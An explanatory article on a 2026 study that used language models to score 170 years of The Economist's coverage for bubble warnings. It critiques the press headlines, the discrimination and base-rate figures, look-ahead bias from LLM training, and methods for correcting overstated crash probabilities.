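# What unusually intense bubble warnings in the press say about future stock returns

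## The study and its finding about press warnings

A stock market bubble occurs when share prices rise well above what companies' expected future profits justify. Journalists have warned of bubbles since at least the railway boom of the 1840s, sometimes rightly but often wrongly, and investors, company boards and regulators have to decide how seriously to take these warnings. Testing whether warnings in general help predict share prices is harder than checking whether one came true, because it requires a very long run of coverage, a measure of how alarmed the writers were, and a record of what prices did next.

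In November 2026 three economists from London Business School and the University of Cambridge, Marco Grotteria, Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, reported using language models to score the archive of *The Economist*, the British weekly. According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news item, the archive covers nearly 796,000 articles from 1843 to 2013, and the economists examined 22 bubbles in ten countries. The bubbles include the railway mania, the dot-com boom in internet shares of the late 1990s and the housing boom before the financial crisis of 2008. The paper is on SSRN, a website where economists post research, usually before a journal has accepted it.

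Most of the publicity came from London Business School's own article about the study, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, by Grotteria and Othen (2026), published on 25 November. In the summary line, the school puts the chance of an AI bubble at 97 percent and advises leaders to prepare for a crash. Within a week, news sites in several languages had covered the study. Readers need four common finance terms to see how far that headline is from the research.

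### Price, return, bubble, crash

A share is a small piece of ownership in a company, and its price is what the latest buyer paid for one. The return is what the owner gains or loses over a period, as a percentage of the starting price. If someone buys a share at 100, receives a dividend of 2 (a cash payment out of profits) and the share is at 104 a year later, the return for that year is 6 percent. A forward return is the return measured from the date of a forecast, such as over the 12 months after a magazine prints a warning. An index tracks a whole market using a kind of average of many share prices. The most important one here is the Nasdaq, which is weighted heavily towards technology companies.

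A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price always depends on guesswork. In a bubble, buyers expect implausibly high profits, or they stop thinking about profits and expect to resell at a higher price. The Chicago Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, cites cryptocurrencies as a reminder that an asset can fetch a high price while paying no dividends. It also recounts the classic cases of the Mississippi and South Sea companies, whose shares rose about tenfold within months in 1719 and 1720 and then lost between 70 and 90 percent of their peak value. Investors' returns depended on when they bought. Someone who bought at 100 before the boom and held on throughout would have ended with between 100 and 300, while someone who bought at the peak would have lost most of their money.

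A crash is a large, fast fall in prices, and it can happen without a bubble. In February and March 2020 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about a third of its value in five weeks because of a pandemic, yet it finished the year higher than it began. A bubble can also end without a crash. Suppose shares trade at 100 when expected profits justify only 70. If the price stays at 100 for four years while those profits grow by 10 percent a year, the justified price rises to about 102 and the shares are no longer overpriced.

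Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, define a bubble more narrowly, as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the earlier gains. Under that definition, nobody can know that a market is in a bubble before the crash happens, and a 97 percent chance of a bubble would be a 97 percent chance of a crash. Grotteria and the other two economists instead use their list of 22 past episodes and compare the coverage in bubble months with the coverage in normal ones. The two approaches still overlap somewhat, because bubbles mostly become famous by ending badly, so some episodes are probably on a list of well-known bubbles because they ended in crashes.

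### How the press can be wrong on average and still useful

The study has two main results, and at first they seem to pull against each other.

Press coverage overstates the danger of a crash. On average across the 170-year archive, it implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7 percent of the time, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

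Techkoll also reports that unusually intense warnings, measured as high readings of the economists' index, were historically followed by lower Nasdaq returns over the next 12 to 24 months. Techkoll got this from the Swedish business channel EFN, which got it from CNBC, so the wording may not be exact. Lower returns also don't necessarily mean that investors lost money. The Nasdaq index dates only from 1971, so this finding cannot be based on 170 years of Nasdaq returns.

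Grotteria reconciles the two results in a statement quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*: "The press cries wolf all the time. But sometimes, the wolf does come." The question to ask, Grotteria added, is "whether they are warning louder than usual."

Unlike the boy in the original story, whose cry is always the same and so gets ignored, journalists vary the strength of their warnings. In some years *The Economist* grumbles about valuations, and in others it runs article after article describing a mania. A reader can therefore ignore the average level of alarm, which is too high, and watch how it changes, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos heavy can still show a gain of three. From here on, "warning intensity" means how strongly the press is warning at a given time compared with its own past.

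In a hypothetical example, articles in calm months might imply a 15 percent chance of a crash, when crashes follow 3 percent of the time. In alarmed months they might imply 40 percent, when crashes follow 12 percent of the time. The articles would greatly overstate the risk in both kinds of month, but a crash would still be four times as likely after an alarmed month.

This pattern need not hold, because a magazine could overstate the risk on average and also vary the intensity of its warnings at random. Its intense warnings would then be no more informative than its mild ones. So the finding that the press overstates the risk neither supports nor undermines the result about returns, which needs its own evidence.

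### Three claims that headlines merge

People who write about the study tend to run together three statements about a market:

1. Prices are in a bubble, meaning that they stand well above what expected profits justify.
2. A crash is near.
3. Returns over the next year or two will be below average.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The difference between weak returns and a crash is the easiest to miss, and three invented markets illustrate it. An investor puts 100 into each, and a normal return is 8 percent a year.

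| Market | After one year | After two years | Return over two years | Crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 108 | 116.64 | 16.64 percent | No |
| Slow | 102 | 104.04 | 4.04 percent | No |
| Boom, then crash | 140 | 105 | 5 percent | Yes |

In the slow market the investor earns 2 percent a year and ends up 12.60 short of what an ordinary market would have paid. That is a poor return, quite possibly below inflation, yet nothing happens that a newspaper would put on its front page. In the last market prices rise by 40 percent and then lose a quarter of their value, and the investor finishes with nearly the same amount. A forecaster who predicted weak returns over two years would have been right about both markets, but one who predicted a crash would have been right only about the last. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone who had borrowed money to invest or had to sell during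 the fall.

A bubble can last for years before prices crash. In a December 1996 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US central bank, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in share prices. The Nasdaq nearly quadrupled before it peaked in March 2000, and by October 2002 it had fallen below its level on the day of the speech. Greenspan's worry looks sensible in hindsight, but anyone who took it to mean a crash was imminent would have been wrong for more than three years.

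The economists also distinguish identifying a bubble from predicting when it will burst, according to Techkoll. The Intellectualist's *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (2026) says that none of the study's figures measures the probability of an imminent crash or a wider economic downturn, yet its subtitle has economists warning of a collapse to rival the dot-com crash. 24 Канал's *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Wilkins's article, conflates the two entirely. It reports Grotteria's remark that journalists are now warning more loudly than usual, then tells readers this means the bubble exists and will burst very soon. The writer, not Grotteria, added the prediction that it will burst.

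Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can spot a bubble before it bursts. Guo (2026) recalls in *Are we in an AI bubble?* that Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, told an American radio podcast in 2013 that the word "bubble" "drives me nuts, frankly", and challenged other economists to predict the next one. Fama thinks prices already reflect what investors know. If shares were clearly too expensive, he argues, people would sell until they no longer were, so talk of bubbles is hindsight unless somebody can show in advance that prices will fall. Robin Greenwood, who has worked on this challenge for years, answered it with two co-authors in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). Goetzmann and colleagues extended that work and found that booms do not reliably predict crashes, though they do predict bigger swings in both directions. Others are more willing to identify a bubble as it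 happens. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026), in *From Innovation to Speculation*, see clear signs of one in most of the "Magnificent Seven", the giant US technology companies, and the economist Owen Lamont told Lichtenberg (2026), in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*, that the odds of an AI bubble had reached 70 percent. The new study's result about weaker returns is the closest it comes to the kind of prediction Fama asked for.

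### The school's headline and the study

Against that background, the headline on Grotteria and Othen's article is odd. "Bursting" and "major market collapse" both imply that a crash is near or already under way. The summary line adds the claim that prices are in a bubble, based on the highest estimate available, though two alternative methods in the study put the chance at about 40 percent. Neither line includes the weaker returns, the economists' most practical finding for investors.

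The dates do not fit either. The 97 percent is a reading for September 2026, so it cannot show that a bubble was bursting in late November. There were reasons to say "bursting" at the time. Two days after the school's article, 中财网 reported that shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were about 48 percent below their peak. But that evidence comes from share prices, not from back issues of *The Economist*. The picture the school chose for the article adds little support. It shows an index falling 2.6 percent in a morning, from 24,450 to 23,820, which is well short of a crash.

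The economists found that the crash forecast implicit in press coverage was about three and a half times too high. A headline telling readers to expect a major market collapse is the kind of warning they learned to discount. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Grotteria's, and the remarks that Wilkins quotes are much more careful. The research supports a milder headline: press warnings about AI shares are unusually strong, and in the past such warnings have tended to come before a weaker year or two for technology stocks.

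## Measuring how intensely the press is warning

Identifying unusually strong warnings requires a measure of their strength in every month of the record, and its values for 1845 and 1999 must be comparable. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis built a monthly index by selecting the articles about finance in *The Economist*, having a language model score them, and combining the scores. A mistake at any of these steps would carry over into the result about returns.

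### From articles to monthly scores

The economists kept around 468,000 of the archive's nearly 796,000 articles as "containing substantive discussions of financial markets", according to Wilkins. That is 59 percent, or more than 50 articles in an average weekly issue. The magazine's early focus on business helps explain the high number. In the late 1840s its full title included the words "Bankers' Gazette" and "Railway Monitor", and it printed column after column on grain prices, bank reserves and railway shares. The 468,000 therefore presumably include many routine market reports that contain no warnings, which is useful because building the index requires examples of calm coverage as well as alarmed coverage.

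The language model then gave each of these articles several scores. Wilkins mentions scores for the presence of specific financial indicators and the intensity of speculative narratives. 中财网 lists four kinds of language: excessive speculation, worry about valuations, warnings from regulators, and euphoria among investors. A language model can recognise the same theme in different vocabularies, which matters here because a Victorian editor might write "mania" where a modern one writes "bubble". The older method of counting words from a fixed list would have worked less well.

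Statements from regulators and worry about valuations are warnings, but euphoria is not. A cheerful article about clerks and clergymen getting rich on railway shares could score high on euphoria without warning anybody. The index therefore measures how much the magazine's coverage resembles coverage of a bubble, which is a little broader than alarm. If high readings precede weak returns, the useful information could be in the reports of excited investors, and the editors' disapproval might add nothing. Separate results for each theme would show whether this is so, but press accounts of the study give only the combined index.

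*Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) sets out to measure investors' beliefs. It starts from theories in which bubbles grow out of those beliefs, and reasons that the stories circulating in a market reflect investors' states of mind. It then turns news into features that the theories suggest and uses them to predict bubbles. On this approach, an excited article is evidence whether or not its writer approves of the excitement. Theory also limits the choice of features, which is an advantage because a researcher who can try dozens of them can nearly always find a few that happened to be high in 1999.

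Scores for single articles still have to be combined into a monthly series. An economist who did something similar described the procedure for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The economist took about 300 random *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month, gave the headlines one at a time to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and asked whether, for example, industrial production would rise, fall or change in an uncertain direction. The economist then combined the answers by month. If 90 headlines pointed up, 150 pointed down and 60 were unclear, one could score the month as (90 − 150) / 300, or −20 percent.

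*The Economist* supplies around 230 financial articles in an average month, so its monthly figures are somewhat noisy. If 20 percent of them normally express worry about valuations, a rise to 25 percent would mean about a dozen extra articles, and one special report on the stock market could account for most of those. A single month's jump is therefore weak evidence that the magazine's tone has changed, which is one reason to combine several themes and months.

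### Three models for one index

Three statistical models turned the scores into bubble readings, each using different weights, which can change a reading considerably. Suppose that in one month speculation, valuation worry and euphoria are 3, 2 and 3 points above normal, while regulators are silent, at 0. With equal weights, the reading is 2. If regulators get half the weight and the other themes share the rest equally, it is 1.33.

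Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a Chinese-language item from the Russian state news agency, identifies the model that produced the 97 percent bubble probability as a dynamic factor model. Press accounts call the other two models, which gave about 40 percent, only "alternative" models and don't describe their rules. The choice of weights is one of the most important decisions in the study, since the results differ this much even though the models use text from the same magazine.

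Economists often use dynamic factor models to track the state of an economy. Nobody can observe that state directly, but it pushes employment, retail sales and factory output in the same direction. Here the hidden quantity would be the general bubble mood of the magazine's coverage. In its simplest form the model has two equations:

xᵢ(t) = λᵢ · f(t) + eᵢ(t)

f(t) = φ · f(t − 1) + u(t)

In the top equation, xᵢ(t) is the score for theme i in month t, for instance valuation worry in March 1999, and f(t) is the hidden mood, which economists call the factor. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the theme responds to the mood. The last term, eᵢ(t), covers anything that affected only that theme, such as a new regulator who gave many speeches. In the bottom equation, each month's mood is a fraction φ of the previous month's plus a new shock u(t), so the mood persists from month to month.

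If the previous month's estimate of the mood was 1.0 and φ is 0.9, the forecast for the new month is 0.9. For simplicity, this example sets all the loadings to 1 and gives equal weight to the forecast and the average of the four new scores. If all four scores come in at 1.9, the new estimate is 1.4. If only euphoria comes in at 1.9 and the others stay at 0.9, the average is 1.15 and the new estimate is about 1.03. The estimate therefore changes much more when the themes move together than when one moves alone.

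The model also gives higher estimates when a mood lasts, since a high estimate in one month raises the forecast for the next. This seems sensible, because economic historians who measured speculation from text over the long run found that banking crises become significantly more likely after several years of high speculation. Their finding suggests that a sustained high reading deserves more attention than a spike.

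The factor in the two equations is whatever makes the scores move together, though, and neither equation ties it to bubbles. It could be the mood of the market, but it could also be a change in house style that made every article a bit more dramatic. The factor also has no natural units, so turning it into a probability takes another step. A common choice is logistic regression, a formula that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 and that researchers fit to months they have already labelled as bubble or normal. A reading of 97 percent would then depend on the labels as well as on the articles.

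Hindsight can also affect the index at this stage. Researchers usually estimate the loadings from the whole sample, so coverage from 2008 affects how much weight euphoria gets in 1845. Many also "smooth" the factor, revising each month's estimate using later months. Both methods are fine for writing history, but to test whether a reader in 1999 could have used the index, researchers would need to estimate everything from text already in print by then.

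### How an archive ending in 2013 gives a reading for 2026

The archive stops in 2013, but the most quoted reading is for September 2026. Sputnik reports that the economists projected the index forward to that date but doesn't explain how.

The September 2026 reading is above the dot-com peak, so it almost certainly uses new data, most likely recent articles scored in the same way. A dynamic factor model can produce forecasts without new articles, but they drift back to normal over time. With φ at 0.98, the mood takes almost three years to lose half its strength, so less than 5 percent of the December 2013 mood would remain after the 153 months to September 2026.

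It is unclear from press accounts whether those articles came from *The Economist*. If they came from another publication, or from a website that publishes more and shorter pieces than the printed magazine did, the switch could explain some of the increase since 2013. The economists could check this by scoring both sources for a period that both cover, such as 2003 to 2013, and comparing the two series.

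### The 22 bubbles

The economists tested the index against their list of 22 past bubbles. Besides the episodes already mentioned, the list evidently includes the American savings and loan crisis, which the economists name among the index's successes in a passage that Wilkins quotes. Savings and loans were local mortgage lenders, hundreds of which failed in the 1980s and early 1990s after interest rates rose and many lenders gambled on property. Unlike the dot-com boom, the crisis is hardly remembered as a bubble in share prices. An index that does well on a list like this is detecting financial excess in general, which may or may not be what an owner of technology shares needs.

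News reports do not say who drew up the list, which matters because the list may depend partly on coverage in *The Economist* itself. Historians of financial manias read old newspapers, and the magazine is an obvious source for British manias. If an episode entered the history books partly because the magazine called it a mania at the time, the index will match the list for reasons that have little to do with the magazine's judgment. Booms that the press ignored and historians forgot would be missing from both. A list drawn up from prices alone would avoid the problem.

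Someone also had to choose the start and end dates of each bubble. Coverage tends to be most intense near the peak, so the index would look better if the dot-com bubble were dated from 1998 rather than 1995.

### What 74 percent means

Techkoll reports that the index was higher in the bubble month in 74 percent of comparisons between a bubble month and a normal month, and in 94 percent for the dot-com bubble. This percentage, known as the AUC ("area under the curve"), measures how well the index separates bubble months from normal ones.

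An invented example shows how to calculate discrimination. Three bubble months have index readings of 40, 55 and 70, and four normal months have readings of 20, 30, 45 and 60. Pairing every bubble month with every normal month gives twelve comparisons. The reading of 40 is higher than two of the normal readings, 55 is higher than three, and 70 is higher than all four. The bubble month has the higher reading in nine of the twelve pairs, so discrimination is 75 percent, very close to the real figure. A useless index would score 50 percent and a perfect one 100 percent.

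Halving all seven readings would leave the result at 75 percent, because it depends only on their order. It doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the event happens.

Press reports differ on what the 94 percent measures. Wilkins describes it as the index's probability for the period leading up to the dot-com crash. Techkoll gives it as a share of comparisons, and Sputnik separately reports that the dynamic factor model put the probability of a bubble at 92 percent at the peak in 2000. The Techkoll and Sputnik accounts are consistent, because the 94 percent measures how well the index separated dot-com months from normal ones, while the 92 percent is the probability of a bubble at one moment. Wilkins most likely mistook the measure of separation for a probability. 中财网 reports the 74 percent differently, as the share of bubble periods in which the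 index picked up the signal. That would be a hit rate, which is of little use without the number of false alarms, because an index that always signaled a bubble would catch all 22.

The 74 percent is also less precise than one might expect from an archive of 468,000 articles. Months within the same bubble resemble one another, so each extra month adds little information, and the study effectively has closer to 22 observations than to several hundred. If each bubble counts as one observation, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the mid-80s. The 94 percent comes from a single bubble, which anyone testing such an index would expect it to detect.

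### How often an alarm would be right

Discrimination measures how well the readings separate known bubble months from known normal ones, but an investor who sees a high reading wants to know how likely it is that the current month is a bubble month. That probability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all months that belong to a bubble.

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 months, 1,000 are bubble months. Index readings are assumed to follow a bell curve in normal months and the same curve shifted upwards in bubble months. Discrimination of 74 percent then corresponds to a shift of 0.91 standard deviations, so the two curves overlap heavily. An alarm goes off when the index rises above the level that only 10 percent of normal months exceed.

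The alarm goes off in 900 of the 9,000 normal months and 355 of the 1,000 bubble months, so 28 percent of its 1,255 alarms are correct. With discrimination of 94 percent, the dot-com level, the shift is 2.2 standard deviations and the alarm goes off in 820 bubble months. Even then, only 48 percent of alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is right 28 percent of the time raises the probability of a bubble from 10 percent to 28 percent. That would justify looking harder at one's investments without assuming that there is a bubble.

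The 10 percent was an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measured figure because the result depends on how you count the bubbles on the study's list. If they lasted three years on average, they add up to 66 bubble years. If a bubble in any of the ten countries counts as a bubble for the whole index, and none of them overlap, 39 percent of the 170 years would be bubble years. Counting each country separately gives 66 out of 1,700 country-years, or 4 percent.

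| Share of months in a bubble | Alarms that are right, at 74 percent discrimination | Alarms that are right, at 94 percent discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 13 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| 39 percent | 69 percent | 84 percent |

An index with the same skill could be right only one time in eight, or more than two times in three, depending on the base rate. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler would favour a low base rate. In an abstract reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they call bubbles "extremely rare" in American data from 1792 to 2024, although their definition is stricter than most. For an investor in one country's stock market, the upper rows of the table are probably the most relevant.

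### One magazine and 170 years of prose

*The Economist* is a useful source because it has appeared every week since 1843, has always covered finance, and has kept roughly the same free-market outlook. But it is a single magazine, and only sixteen people edited it between 1843 and 2013. Most of its articles carry no byline, so a researcher cannot easily distinguish a change in the market from the arrival of a gloomier finance writer. Because the magazine is British, it also presumably printed more about manias in London than about those in countries where it had no correspondent.

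Some evidence suggests that the choice of publication matters. In *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021) measured the themes in 7 million *New York Times* articles over 150 years and 2 million *Wall Street Journal* articles over 130 years. Panic stood out as a predictor of the market in the *Times*, while a theme about stock bubbles emerged as a negative predictor in the *Journal*. They conclude that news outlets tailor their stories to their readers. The *Journal* result gives some support to the London and Cambridge economists, since bubble talk in another financial publication also preceded weaker markets. But they might have found something different in a general newspaper, so claims about "the press" are really about the financial press, or even a single publication.

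Changes in style are harder to deal with. Victorian journalists wrote long, formal sentences and moralised freely about gamblers, while modern journalists write short sentences and put jokes in the headline. If the language model rates modern prose as more excited than Victorian prose, every recent month gets a higher score, and months from 1999 score higher than normal months from the 1850s partly because of style. The dot-com bubble came late in the archive, so this error could have inflated its 94 percent. For the railway mania, the error would have the opposite effect and make the index look worse than it is.

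The natural way to correct for changes in writing style is to compare each month's coverage with that of the recent past, such as the previous twenty years, so that articles from 1999 are compared with those from the 1980s. The economists seem to have had something like this in mind, since Wilkins quotes them as attaching importance to coverage that "rises well above its own history". The length of the history they used would matter. With a five-year window, intense warnings during a long bubble would start to look normal while the bubble was still growing, whereas a hundred-year window would again compare articles written in very different styles.

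### A reader who knows how the story ended

A language model's score for an old article may be affected by what the model has learned about later events. In April 1998 *The Economist* ran an editorial headlined "America's bubble economy". Readers could not know then whether it was right, and for almost two years it looked wrong. A model that scores the editorial today was trained on thousands of later books and articles about the dot-com crash. It might rate the warning as especially intense because of the wording, or because its training data associate American technology shares in the late 1990s with disaster.

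This is a form of look-ahead bias, an error in which a forecast for a past date uses information that became available only later. Researchers also call it leakage, because knowledge of the outcome influences a reading that should be blind to it. The extreme case is memorisation, in which a model can reproduce particular facts, such as the month in which the Nasdaq peaked. Such a model may appear to predict a crash from an old article when it is only recalling one.

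Leakage is less of a danger when a model scores articles than when it forecasts prices. The model can answer "does this article describe shares as overpriced?" from the text alone, whereas "will prices fall?" can lead it to draw on anything in its training data. But vague questions about a narrative's intensity still leave plenty of room for leakage. The bias should also be worst for the most famous episodes, because they fill the most training text. The figure is 94 percent for the dot-com bubble and 74 percent overall, but we cannot tell from these percentages alone whether the gap comes from serious leakage or from how much *The Economist* wrote about that bubble.

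A fairly modest leak would make the scores look noticeably more accurate than they are. If knowledge of the outcome raised the scores of bubble months by 0.3 standard deviations, removing that effect would lower discrimination from 74 percent to 67 percent. In the example with 10 percent bubble months, the share of alarms that are right would fall from 28 percent to 22 percent.

Researchers have several ways to guard against this, and none is perfect:

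- They can remove names, dates and figures before the model reads an article. This makes recognition harder, but an article about railway scrip or internet start-ups gives away its decade anyway, and the deletions remove some of the meaning too.
- They can use a model whose training text ends before the period in question. That is the cleanest solution, but it would take a whole series of models to cover 170 years, and the surviving text from before 1845 is a thin diet for a language model.
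- They can test the index only on events after the model's training ended. No leakage is possible then, but that leaves a few years at most and perhaps one bubble.
- They can ask the model to guess the date of each disguised article and what happened next. If it guesses well, the disguise has failed.

Some economists design their studies to avoid leakage. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2022) studied how stories about past stock market crashes affect what investors believe today in *Crash Narratives*, and in a 2024 revision they describe their method as one that avoids leakage from language models. Mai and Pukthuanthong used an older technique, a topic model, which starts from a few seed words for each theme and learns from the articles which other words go with them. It starts with no knowledge of history, so researchers can fit it using only the text available up to a given date. Mai and Pukthuanthong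 report that their procedure deals with both look-ahead bias and changes in the meaning of words. A topic model interprets text much more crudely than a modern language model and can easily miss irony, which is a drawback with *The Economist*. Still, if a topic model fitted only to text published before 2000 also rated the coverage of 1999 as exceptional, leakage would be a much less likely explanation for the index's success.

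Hindsight cannot affect the September 2026 reading, as it may have affected the historical ones, because no training data can include what happens next. If hindsight did improve the index's 74 percent record, that record overstates how well the index can do now.

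## Correcting for a press that warns of too many crashes

On average, coverage in *The Economist* implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, when the actual chance was 5.7 percent. Sputnik and 中财网 both report these figures. A reader who wants to use a warning therefore needs to lower the implied probability to a realistic level.

### What the two percentages measure

Neither news report says how far prices had to fall to count as a major crash, but the 5.7 percent allows a rough guess. Over 170 years, or 2,040 months, 5.7 percent is about 116 months. Each crash comes within six months of six monthly starting points, so 116 months would mean about 19 well-separated crashes in one market, or one every nine years. One-day collapses like the one in October 1987 are rarer than that, and ordinary falls of 10 percent are more common. The rate would fit a definition such as a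 fall of a fifth or more, though the economists may have used something else.

Journalists rarely print a probability, so the economists had to infer one from the text, and neither report explains how. The average of 20 percent almost certainly comes from a reading of the articles that took no account of what happened next. If the economists had fitted a logistic regression to past crashes, with the article scores as inputs, its predictions would have averaged 5.7 percent over the same months, because the fitting procedure makes the average prediction equal the actual crash rate. Perhaps the language model estimated how likely a crash would seem to someone who believed each article.

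*The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023) used language models to generate 120 years of economic expectations from old news. These expectations closely matched existing surveys and contained many of the same errors. So a model can apparently recover what people believed at the time from newspapers, including their mistakes, at least for the decades with survey data.

The model may also add its own errors. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The forecasts extended trends for too long, as people's forecasts do, and were too optimistic and overconfident. Optimism would lower an implied crash probability, so it can't explain why 20 percent is too high. But interpreting prose is a different task, and a model might convert "shares look dear" into a 20 percent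 chance of a crash when the writer meant 5 percent. In that case, much of the exaggeration would come from the model rather than the magazine.

Human readers could rate a few hundred of the same articles to find out. The answer hardly matters for the correction, as long as the same model rates new articles in the same way. If the economists changed the model or reworded the question, they would have to work out the correction again.

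### Badly calibrated and still informative

The invented months below have the same two averages as the study.

| Tone of coverage | Months | Implied chance of a crash | Months with a crash in the next six | How often a crash followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 600 | 10 percent | 12 | 2 percent |
| Uneasy | 300 | 30 percent | 27 | 9 percent |
| Alarmed | 100 | 50 percent | 18 | 18 percent |
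| All months | 1,000 | 20 percent | 57 | 5.7 percent |

The coverage is badly calibrated but ranks the months correctly, so a reader who knew the figures in the last column could use them in place of those in the third. Someone who announced a 5.7 percent chance every month would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help readers tell one month from another.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, penalises both faults. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a crash counts as 1 and no crash as 0, so a lower score is better. The raw coverage scores 0.078, the unchanging forecast of 5.7 percent scores 0.054, and the coverage corrected with the last column scores 0.051. Taking the magazine literally was therefore less accurate than ignoring it and using the unchanging forecast. The corrected coverage was more accurate than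 the unchanging forecast, but only by about 5 percent, because crashes are rare and 82 of the 100 alarmed months passed without one.

### Working out a correction

Press accounts of the study give only the two averages, so correcting any other reading takes an assumption about how the exaggeration varies.

One option is to correct the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.25, and 5.7 percent is odds of 0.0604, so the coverage overstated the odds by a factor of about 4.14. A reading of 40 percent is odds of 0.667, and dividing by 4.14 gives corrected odds of 0.161. This is a probability of 0.161 / 1.161, or about 14 percent.

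Statisticians call this a constant shift in log-odds, because dividing the odds by a fixed number is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from their logarithm. If q is the probability that the coverage implies and p is the corrected one, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) − 1.42

A simpler option is to divide the probability itself by 3.5, which is 20 divided by 5.7.

| Chance the coverage implies | Corrected by a constant shift in log-odds | Corrected by dividing by 3.5 |
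|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 5.7 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 40 percent | 13.9 percent | 11.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 19.5 percent | 14.3 percent |
| 80 percent | 49.2 percent | 22.9 percent |

The methods give nearly the same results for mild warnings but very different results for strong ones. Division assumes that the press exaggerates by the same multiple however worried it is, so the corrected probability of a crash can never exceed 29 percent, even if the coverage treats a crash as certain.

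A constant shift assumes, more specifically, that writers start with too high a base rate for crashes but weigh each month's evidence properly. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, evidence adds a term for its strength to the log-odds a person started with. These writers' log-odds will therefore be too high by the same amount every month. This plausibly describes a habitual worrier, so the constant shift is the better default.

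The two averages cannot confirm it, though. Writers may also overreact or underreact to the evidence, and a more general formula allows for that:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log(q / (1 − q))

If b is 1, this correction is the constant shift. For any b, you can choose a so that a reading of 20 percent corrects to 5.7 percent. If b is 0.5, the writers react twice as strongly as the evidence warrants, and a reading of 40 percent corrects to 9 percent. If b is 2, they underreact, and the same reading corrects to 30 percent. If b is 0, every reading corrects to 5.7 percent, and the warnings don't help predict crashes. The famous comparison fits all of these cases, so it can't show whether a crash is more likely after a strong warning than a mild one, or by how much. Finding out requires crash frequencies at several levels of alarm, like those in the invented table.

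Even the factor of 4.1 is approximate, because correcting the average gives a different result from correcting each month and then averaging. Suppose the coverage implied 5 percent in three quarters of months and 65 percent in the rest, still averaging 20 percent. Dividing each month's odds by 4.1 would give corrected figures that average 8.7 percent, well above 5.7. Bringing that average down to 5.7 percent would take a factor of about 7, which would correct a 40 percent reading to less than 9 percent.

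The small number of crashes adds to the uncertainty. If there were about 19, the true six-month frequency could plausibly be between 3.4 and 8.7 percent. The corrected value of a 40 percent reading would then be between about 9 and 20 percent.

None of these corrections applies to the 97 percent for September 2026, which is a bubble probability.

### The claim that a crash always followed

Sputnik also makes the much stronger claim that a crash followed whenever the bubble index rose above 40 to 50 percent. Techkoll, 中财网 and Wilkins don't mention such a threshold, and Sputnik gives neither the number of cases nor a time limit. Without those details, the claim shouldn't count as evidence.

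If the index is on the same scale as the implied crash probability, the claim contradicts a constant shift, which puts the crash risk at those levels at 14 to 19 percent. The claim could still be literally true of a few episodes. If the index passed the threshold three times and a crash followed each time, the true crash rate could still be as low as 37 percent by the usual 95 percent standard.

Choosing the threshold afterwards would also help the warning signal look perfect. If the highest reading on record came before a crash, a researcher can set the threshold just below that reading and report that every reading above the threshold correctly warned of a crash. The lack of a time limit matters just as much, because if major crashes happen at random about once every nine years, about two thirds of all dates are followed by one within a decade, regardless of what magazines print.

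### Investors overestimate crashes too

Investor surveys, which need no language model to interpret the answers, show the same bias. Robert Shiller, who co-wrote *Crash Narratives*, has surveyed individual and institutional investors since 1989. He asks them for the probability of a severe crash in the next six months, the same horizon as in the study of *The Economist*. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defines such a crash as a fall on the scale of 19 October 1987, when the US market dropped 22.61 percent, or 28 October 1929, when it dropped 12.82 percent.

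They prefer to ask people about their beliefs rather than infer them from prices, because prices also reflect attitudes to risk. Someone who pays 3 for insurance that pays out 100 in a crash may think the chance of a crash is 3 percent, or may think it is 1 percent but badly want to avoid the loss.

The median answer between 1989 and 2015 was 10 percent, according to *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*, a summary from the NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper. The actual frequency in data from 1929 to 1988 was 1.7 percent, which matches two crashes in 120 half-years. Two crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but even the top of the plausible range, about 6 percent, is well below the median answer. The mean answer was probably higher than the median, since a few answers of 50 or 90 percent can raise the mean with little effect on the median.

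The investors' median estimate was nearly six times the true frequency, compared with three and a half times for the press. The larger multiple doesn't show that investors are worse judges, because the survey covers a much rarer kind of crash, and small probabilities are easy to overstate by a large multiple. But survey respondents chose their own numbers, so their overestimates make it less likely that the press's apparent bias is only a quirk of the language model.

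### Why the press might warn too often

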